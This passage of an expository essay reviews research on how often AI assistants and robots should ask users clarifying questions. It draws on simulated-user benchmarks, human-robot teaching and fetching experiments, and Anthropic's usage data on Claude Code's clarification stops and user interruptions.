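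The best order for the person to answer in depends on all the waiting tasks together. Suppose task A is urgent and its missing fact is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its fact probably isn't. With only these two, the person should answer A first. If task C, which only the person can resolve, is also waiting, the person should answer B first while A's agent searches the records, because that search has a 75% chance of succeeding and would leave the person free for C. Wang and colleagues prove that no priority score calculated from each task separately always gives the right order.

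Their own method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07% of the optimum. That was 18% lower than always asking and 29% lower than searching once before asking. They then had GPT-6.1 Sol agents carry out purchasing tasks in groups of four. When searches had a high cost and the person was available only a quarter of the time, coordination saved 11% on average compared with agents deciding separately. The saving varied widely among the ten groups, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points. With the same high search cost but a person who was always available, coordination produced no saving.

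### How the simulated people behave

The simulated people in these tests differ in how cooperative they are. The person in Wang and colleagues' model is often unavailable. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested an inattentive user who, on 20% of turns, gave a reply such as "Just go with your best guess". REVOIR still did well, although its internal model did not account for such replies. But the chance of a dismissive reply was the same at every turn, so this user did not grow tired of questions.

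None of the three cost models penalizes later questions more heavily than earlier ones. Wang and colleagues apply fixed penalties for notifying the person and for each answer. REVOIR's question-answering test penalizes only long messages, so at the smallest budget a question of under 100 words with an answer of under 50 incurs no penalty, however many came before it. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question. In their animal game, 12 questions at 0.01 each add up to a penalty of 0.12. If the penalty instead started at 0.01 and rose by 0.01 with each question, the total would be 0.78, more than the 0.76 that the agent earned on average from its guesses. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their cost model is a simplification and suggest refining it through research with users.

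Simulated users may also correct agents more readily than people do. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had nine people from their university read logged conversations and judge whether the final answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers it rejected. According to the researchers, six of those 10 looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. If real users let more wrong answers pass, answering first and relying on corrections is less attractive than these tests suggest.

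The larger gap for telling a mistaken belief from a different preference is in what the simulated people know.

| Test | What the agent has to find out | What the simulated person knows |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, questions | which meaning the user intends | exactly what they meant |
| Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, household | the user's preferences | their own preferences |
| Dong and colleagues | an animal, a disease or a preference | the animal, or their own symptoms or tastes |
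| Pu and colleagues; Gulati and colleagues | a detail removed from the instruction | the removed detail |
| Wang and colleagues | a missing requirement | the correct requirement |

The hidden variable is sometimes a fact, such as a patient's disease, rather than a preference. But none of these set-ups gives the person a false belief that the agent must discover. In REVOIR's prompts, for example, the simulated user knows what they meant. Pu and colleagues delete or blur details in the instructions but don't add false ones.

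### Tracking Ana's belief as well as her goal

REVOIR's formal model has the same limitation as the basic assistance game. In both, the probability of a user's message or action depends on the actual state of the world and what the user wants, not on what the user believes.

Suppose the robot is 75% confident that she wants a mug, and assumes that people go to the place that looks best to them 95% of the time. It then sees her walk to the cupboard. If it tracks only her goal, it can explain her going there for a mug only as a slip, which it expects 5% of the time, so the probability that she wants a mug falls to 14%. If it also allows a 50% chance that she hasn't heard about the move, the probability falls only to 61%.

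With the earlier payoffs, a perfect answer to "What are you looking for?" is worth 1.4 to the first robot and 1.9 to the second. If asking reduces the payoff by 1.5, the first robot stays out of Ana's way without asking. The second robot estimates that staying out is worth 0 and that asking is worth 4.6 after subtracting the 1.5. Because the first robot is wrong about what Ana knows, it undervalues the question that would have corrected its mistake.

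If the penalty for asking were only 1, both robots would ask, then fetch a mug when she requested one. But the first would treat her walk as a slip and have no reason to tell her about the dishwasher. The second would calculate a 95% chance that she hadn't heard, so it could tell her and save her the same walk tomorrow.

To track both goals and beliefs, the agent would need hypotheses that combine them, such as "she wants a mug and thinks the mugs are in the cupboard". REVOIR already writes its hypotheses as sentences, so it could include these without a new algorithm. However, pairing five goals with three beliefs gives 15 hypotheses, so with five candidate questions the agent would have to simulate 75 answers, compared with 25 for goals alone.

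It would also have to predict Ana's words and actions from what she believes instead of from the actual situation. Otherwise, its simulated answers would make it overrate asking whether she wants what is in the cupboard. When it mentions the dishwasher, it would have to update the belief it attributes to her while allowing for the chance that she doesn't accept the correction.

Finally, the agent would have to judge results by the actual situation, even when Ana's replies reflect her mistaken belief about it. A programmer who thinks a package is missing may approve a plan to reinstall it, but that approval doesn't mean the plan will fix the error. An agent that scores plans by whether the simulated user accepts them would score this plan well even if the error remained.

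Researchers could test such an agent by varying the simulated user's belief as well as the goal, much as in the proposed test with three programmers. They should not tell a model playing an uninformed Ana where the mugs really are until the robot mentions it, because the model might reveal the location in its answers.

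## How many questions people tolerate

The penalty for asking Ana a question has been an invented number so far, and simulated users don't get annoyed. To find out how much questions bother real people, researchers have had people work with robots that ask more or less often, or in different ways. They then asked people which robot they preferred, timed the exchanges, or counted the questions that people ignored. These measures can't be directly compared with the value of a fetched mug, but they give some idea of which questions people mind least.

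### Constant questions and questions by invitation

In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (2010), Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz had 24 people teach simple concepts to Simon, a humanoid robot. A "house", for example, was any pink triangle on top of any square. The teacher put two paper shapes in front of Simon and said whether they made a house. Simon could then ask for a particular example, such as one with the bottom piece replaced by a large pink circle. In an earlier pilot, *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz had Simon ask with gestures. Afterwards, they suspected that a steady stream of questions could take too much control away from the teacher.

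Each person taught four concepts, and Simon followed a different rule each time:

| Rule | When Simon asked a question |
|---|---|
| Never | not at all |
| Constant | after every example the teacher labelled |
| Conditional | when the last example had taught it nothing, or when over 80% of possible examples would teach it nothing |
| By invitation | only when the teacher said "Do you have any questions?" |

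Simon learned significantly better when it asked questions, and the three rules for asking worked about equally well. Without questions, only 6 of the 24 teachers taught it the exact concept. People also preferred the sessions with questions, and found Simon more intelligent, more engaging and easier to teach in them.

Some people liked constant questions because they didn't have to think of examples themselves, while others felt bombarded or sidelined. On a scale from 1 (the teacher had complete control) to 7 (Simon did), the average rating for constant questions was 4.46. That is close to equal control, but significantly less for the teacher than under any other rule.

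When the researchers made 24 people choose between the conditional rule and questions by invitation, two thirds chose invitation, mostly because it gave them more control. The rest thought the conditional rule took less effort and felt more balanced. With so few people, a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time even if people in general were evenly divided. Constant questions were not an option.

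The experimenter had told teachers that they could ignore Simon's requests. Teachers answered a larger share of the questions when Simon asked constantly than under the other two rules, although Cakmak and colleagues had expected people to ignore constant questions most. One likely reason is that Simon could only ask for one piece to change at a time, so it sometimes asked for an uninformative example on the way to a useful one. This happened more often under the conditional and invitation rules. Teachers noticed, and most of the questions they declined under the conditional rule were uninformative. With constant questions, they declined a larger share of the informative ones. Both uninformative questions and too many questions therefore seem to make people less willing to answer.

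The comparison has some weaknesses. The session without questions always came first, so practice may explain part of the improvement in later sessions. Each rule was also tested with a different concept, and some people found certain concepts easier to teach. The questions did not save time overall, because people kept teaching after Simon had already learned the concept.

Ana's situation is also different because the participants had come to teach, and answering questions was part of that, whereas she wants coffee. Asking only by invitation would also fail when a question matters most, because Ana has no reason to invite one if she doesn't know that the mugs have moved. The robot could instead turn on a small light to show that it has a question and let her decide whether to hear it. This would keep some of the control that people liked, although she might ignore the light because she thinks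 she knows where the mugs are.

### Asking only when unsure

Asking a robot to fetch something is closer to Ana's case. In *Reducing Errors in Object-Fetching Interactions through Social Feedback*, Whitney, Rosen and colleagues had 16 people ask a Baxter robot for one of six objects by speaking and pointing. The objects were two identical bowls, two identical markers and two identical spoons. The robot asked questions by holding its gripper over an object and saying "this one?"

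The researchers compared three versions of the robot. One never asked questions. Another always asked at least one and kept asking until it was 95% confident. The third asked only when it calculated that a question was worthwhile, based on a reward of 10 for the right object and penalties of 12.5 for the wrong one, 6 for each question and 1 for waiting.

These numbers imply a threshold for asking. Suppose the robot must choose between two spoons, and p is the probability that the person wants the likelier one. Leaving out the option of waiting, handing over that spoon has an expected result of

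10p − 12.5 × (1 − p)

Asking first gives 10 − 6 = 4 if the answer is always right, so the robot should ask when it is less than 73% sure.

Each person made 18 requests to each version. Half the participants stood farther from the objects, which were close together, so pointing was ambiguous. The other half had the objects spread out.

| Objects | Asking when unsure, compared with never asking | Asking when unsure, compared with always asking |
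|---|---|---|
| close together | 11.1 points more accurate; 0.59 seconds slower (not significant) | 1.05 seconds faster; no significant difference in accuracy |
| spread out | no significant difference in speed or accuracy | 3.28 seconds faster; no significant difference in accuracy |

The questions helped only when the request was ambiguous. When the objects were spread out, every version was over 97% accurate and requests took 5.9 seconds on average, so 3.28 seconds is a large saving. When the objects were close together, always asking was not the most accurate policy, because the speech software sometimes transcribed "yes" as "hand" and more questions gave it more chances to make this mistake.

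These results show that needless questions waste time, but not how much people mind them. Whitney and colleagues started from the time a question takes and adjusted the penalty for speed and accuracy, settling on 6. In Brown University's *Robot uses social feedback to fetch objects intelligently* (2017), Rosen also cites time as the reason not to ask when the robot is certain. If annoyance added 2 to the penalty, the robot should ask only when it is less than 64% sure. A designer would need people's ratings to know whether 2 is reasonable.

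Whitney and colleagues suggest that asking questions may also have had the unplanned benefit of making the robot seem more competent. Six of the 16 participants thought it understood phrases like "to the left of the bowl", which it did not. But everyone had used all three versions before answering the survey, so the data can't confirm that the questions were responsible.

### Questions that take little effort to answer

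The total time also depends on what the robot asks. In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2012) had 18 people teach the robot Simon to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour a drink. Simon asked whether a movement it had just made was right, asked for a new demonstration from a certain position, or asked whether some aspect of the task mattered, such as the height of the bottle. It asked two questions of each kind, each when the participant invited it to.

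| Kind of question | Ranked smartest by | Ranked easiest by | Seconds to ask | Seconds to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this movement right? | 3 people | 10 people | 14.1 | 3.3 |
| Can you show me from here? | 2 people | 3 people | 7.4 | 24.1 |
| Does this aspect matter? | 13 people | 5 people | 9.6 | 7.2 |

People clearly considered the questions about aspects of the task smartest, but the differences in ease were not statistically significant. Each kind of question was also paired with a different skill, so the skill could have affected the rankings.

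People answered fastest when Simon asked whether a movement was right, but this exchange was not the quickest overall because Simon had to act out the whole movement first. It took about 17 seconds, roughly the same as a question about an aspect of the task. Some participants had trouble understanding questions about an aspect of the task, and the experimenter had to repeat them. Without those cases, the average time to answer this kind of question fell from 7.2 to 4.1 seconds. A robot that asks Ana a clear question in three seconds probably bothers her less than one that points at several cupboards first, even if she answers "a mug" both times.

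Several participants said that yes/no questions were easy to answer. But one said "yes" to the robot, Simon, and then explained in the survey that this was true only for a full box of cereal. Others didn't trust the robot to understand a longer answer. A short answer can leave out information the robot needs without any sign that it is missing.

Adding information to a question can make the answer more accurate. Cakmak and Thomaz describe an earlier study by Rosenthal, Dey and Veloso on robots that do this, including by giving details of their own state. The question becomes longer, so the robot would have to weigh the person's extra listening time against a lower risk of acting on a wrong answer.

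*ProCompNav* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares yes/no questions with open ones, using a simulated robot that has to find a particular object in a home, such as one of several cabinets. The robot first collects a list of cabinets and then asks yes/no questions that divide the list, such as whether the right one has a mirror. In one set of simulated homes, it succeeded in 24% of runs, compared with 11% for a method that asked open questions about each cabinet as it found it.

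The researchers then put questions from the simulations to 20 people online. Participants looked at a picture of the target object and either pressed "yes", "no" or "don't know", or typed an answer to an open question. After each of five objects, they chose the format they found more comfortable. All 20 preferred the yes/no questions overall, choosing them in 96 of the 100 comparisons.

The preference for yes/no questions is very clear, but the two versions differed in more than format. Each person answered 13 yes/no questions and 27 open ones, because the researchers kept the number of questions each method had asked in the simulations. People may have liked the yes/no version partly because it was shorter. They also had to type their open answers, which takes more effort than pressing a button. If the robot asks Ana aloud what she is looking for, saying "a mug" is hardly more work than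 saying "yes".

The study also shows that simulated users can be a poor guide to how much work a question is for people. In the simulations, the language model playing the user wrote about 110 tokens (words or pieces of words) per run in reply to one or two open questions. The real participants typically answered with one word, and 89% of their answers had at most three. Kwon and colleagues warn that the counts are not directly comparable, since one is in Korean words and the other in tokens. Still, a designer who relied on the simulated user's word count would probably overestimate the work of answering open questions.

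### One interruption or three

A question takes Ana's attention away from whatever she is doing, and she has to return to it afterwards. The trouble this causes doesn't depend only on how many questions the robot asks. A simple way to describe it is

burden = n × q + m × s

where n is the number of questions, q is the effort of answering one, m is the number of separate interruptions, and s is the effort of stopping and returning to the other task. Suppose q is 0.2 and s is 0.5. Three questions in a row then have a burden of 3 × 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.1, while three questions at separate times have a burden of 3 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.1. The person answers the same questions in both cases.

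Kwon and colleagues tested this in a second online study with 20 people. In one condition, participants waited for about 165 seconds while the robot supposedly explored, then answered three yes/no questions spaced about 5 seconds apart. In the other, they waited for about a minute before each question. The total waiting time was similar. Participants could do other work while they waited, and a sound played when a question was ready.

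Fourteen of the 20 people preferred to get the questions together. This fits the idea that each interruption is a burden in itself, but the evidence is weak, because a split at least this uneven would occur about 12% of the time if people had no preference. Only 12 of the 20 answered faster when the questions came together. The researchers also couldn't control what people did while waiting, and an interruption disrupts someone writing an email more than someone looking out of the window.

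The value of s also varies from moment to moment. Interrupting Ana while she is pouring boiling water is worse than interrupting her while she waits for the kettle. An assistant with several questions can reduce the burden by waiting for a pause and asking them together, if the answers will still be useful by then.

They often won't be, as the simulations of delayed answers suggested, especially for questions about the goal. Kwon and colleagues' robot could ask its questions together because it had first collected candidates. A coding agent could similarly read the project first, then ask the user all its questions about the goal before changing any files. Questions about small details can wait until the user returns to look at the result.

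Grouping questions can also mean asking more of them. If Ana first answers "a glass", the robot doesn't need to ask which colour of mug she prefers, but a fixed list of three questions would still include that one. An assistant should therefore drop later questions that an earlier answer has made pointless.

A robot sometimes interrupts someone other than the person it is helping. Cakmak and Thomaz report that Rosenthal and Veloso explored using people as sources of information for a robot navigating in the real world. Unlike Ana, who gets a mug, a person who gives a passing robot directions may get nothing in return. We might therefore expect strangers to tolerate fewer questions, so results from people who are teaching their own robot or asking it for something may not apply to strangers.

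### Questions and interruptions in Claude Code

The experiments lasted minutes, while some people use coding agents for hours every day. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Both happened more on harder tasks, and questions increased faster with difficulty than interruptions did.

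Anthropic reports in this analysis that the agent asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. AI Agent Economy's blog post *Claude Code Auto Mode* misreports this as the agent stopping for clarification twice as often as people interrupt it.

Anthropic also had Claude sort the reasons for stopping, using samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions. (A turn is the period from when the agent starts working until it stops.) These were the most common reasons:

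| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| to offer a choice of approaches | 35% | to supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| to gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| to clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | they had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| to request credentials or access | 12% | they wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
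| to get approval before acting | 11% | to change the requirements | 5% |

About half of the stops offer a choice or clarify a request, so they resemble preference questions. Checking whether the user is mistaken is not among the common reasons for stopping. Such checks may be rare, or Claude may have put them in another category. For example, "Your program uses another environment. Should I switch it over?" could count as offering a choice of approaches.

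The right-hand side of the table is relevant to whether an agent can act first and rely on users to correct it. Users do step in without being asked, and in nearly a third of interruptions they supply context or a correction. But the records don't show how many mistakes users leave uncorrected, so they can't confirm that people object to every wrong reply, as some simulations assume.

Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. Experienced users also more often let the agent work without approving each action. Newer users used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

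Automatic approval in Claude Code removes requests for permission to run a command but not questions about what the user wants, so turning it on doesn't necessarily mean that a person is tired of questions. Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, and some users may simply be changing that setting to suit them. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. They may also attempt harder tasks, which would need more correction.

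According to later usage figures from Anthropic, the average user spends 20 hours per week with Claude Code. People who hate being questioned are unlikely to use it that much, though they might tolerate many questions if the tool saves them enough work. Those who found the questions unbearable may have stopped using it, which would make people seem more tolerant than they are. Others may have learned to avoid questions by writing longer instructions, and the records don't count that effort as a burden.

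The classifications also come from Anthropic's own model, and privacy rules prevent the researchers from reading the sessions to check them. The company cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that features such as Plan Mode may affect how often it asks.

A company with such records could measure tolerance directly by randomly choosing some users to be asked questions slightly more often than others. It could then compare how many questions each group answers, how often they abandon a task and how satisfied they are with the result. Because the groups are random, differences between them would be unlikely to come from the difficulty of the work or the users' experience.

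### Conditions that affect tolerance

None of these studies found a number of questions at which people give up. They suggest several conditions that affect how people react, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

| Condition | When tolerance is probably higher | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of answering | the person can reply with one press or word | strong for buttons against typing, weak for speech |
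| Control | the person can invite or refuse a question | moderate, from one small study of teaching |
| Visible benefit | the question seems likely to help | weak to moderate, from the questions that teachers declined |
| Timing | questions come together, at a pause | weak for grouping, untested here for pauses |
| Repetition | the person has not had many questions already | weak, mostly from comments and complaints |
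| Stakes | a mistake would be serious or hard to undo | none from these studies |

A question is more valuable when the stakes are high, but the people who most need it may not welcome it, because they don't see the stakes as the assistant does. The customer who wanted to cancel the garden hose, for example, thought the request was routine and might have found a question about it fussy, unless the assistant began by saying that the whole order would be cancelled.

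Claude Code asks more questions on complex tasks. This shows when the agent is uncertain, but it doesn't settle when people will tolerate more questions either. A complex task can also have low stakes, such as reorganizing a program that nobody else uses.

Laboratory studies are least able to measure how people respond to repeated questions. In Kwon and colleagues' first study, people answered 40 questions, and half of them finished within 7.5 minutes. But the researchers analysed only completed sessions, so the results would exclude anyone who gave up because of the questions. In Whitney and colleagues' experiment, the robot that always asked put at least one question to each person for each of 18 requests, but nobody rated how the eighteenth compared with the first. People who don't mind 40 questions in one sitting may still object to one question every morning for a month.

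The coding sessions discussed earlier offer some evidence about longer use, since developers repeatedly told agents to stop asking for confirmation. But only people who were annoyed enough complained, so we can't tell how common the annoyance is.

Repeated questions can also become less necessary as the robot learns from the answers. If the robot asks Ana what she is looking for on ten mornings and she says "a mug" each time, it should be more confident on the eleventh, so asking again would be less useful. A robot that keeps asking after that hasn't used her answers. The participants who ignored Simon's uninformative questions were reacting to a similar problem, because they could see that the robot already had the answer.

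### "Did you know?" and "What do you want?"

The people in these studies always knew the relevant facts. They could see the target object, in a picture or on a table, or they knew the concept they were teaching. The robot asked what they wanted or how a task should go, but never whether they had missed something. So none of the studies compares how people react to questions about their knowledge and questions about their preferences.

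People may well react differently to being asked what they want and being asked what they know. "What are you looking for?" suggests that the robot lacks some information, while "Did you know the mugs were moved?" suggests that Ana does. She may be grateful or embarrassed if she didn't know, but if she did, the question may seem condescending, particularly the third time. Some people were suspicious when a robot contradicted them about the coloured balls, so a bad reaction is plausible, although that robot made a statement rather than asking a question.

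The knowledge question, however, is a yes/no question, a type people found comfortable in Kwon and colleagues' study. Its purpose is also clear right away, because it mentions a fact that may be useful to Ana. If the robot asks "What are you looking for?", she can't tell why it is asking and may wonder whether she is in its way.

Even a small difference in how annoying the questions are would matter. In the kitchen example, when everyone who wants a glass knows about the mugs, the knowledge question has a value of 1.7 and "What are you looking for?" has a value of 1.6. If Ana finds the knowledge question more annoying by just over 0.1, the robot should ask what she is looking for. When half of the people who want a glass don't know about the mugs, the knowledge question is the better choice only if it is less annoying by more than 0.7.

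The version of the coloured-ball experiment proposed earlier, in which only some participants know about the swap, could also measure this difference. The robot would ask each person one of the two questions before they open a box, and participants would then rate how annoying, useful and respectful the question was. The ratings of informed people matter most, because "Did you know?" is unnecessary for them. With about 64 informed people per question, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Asking the same people the same question over several days would also show whether one wording becomes tiresome sooner.
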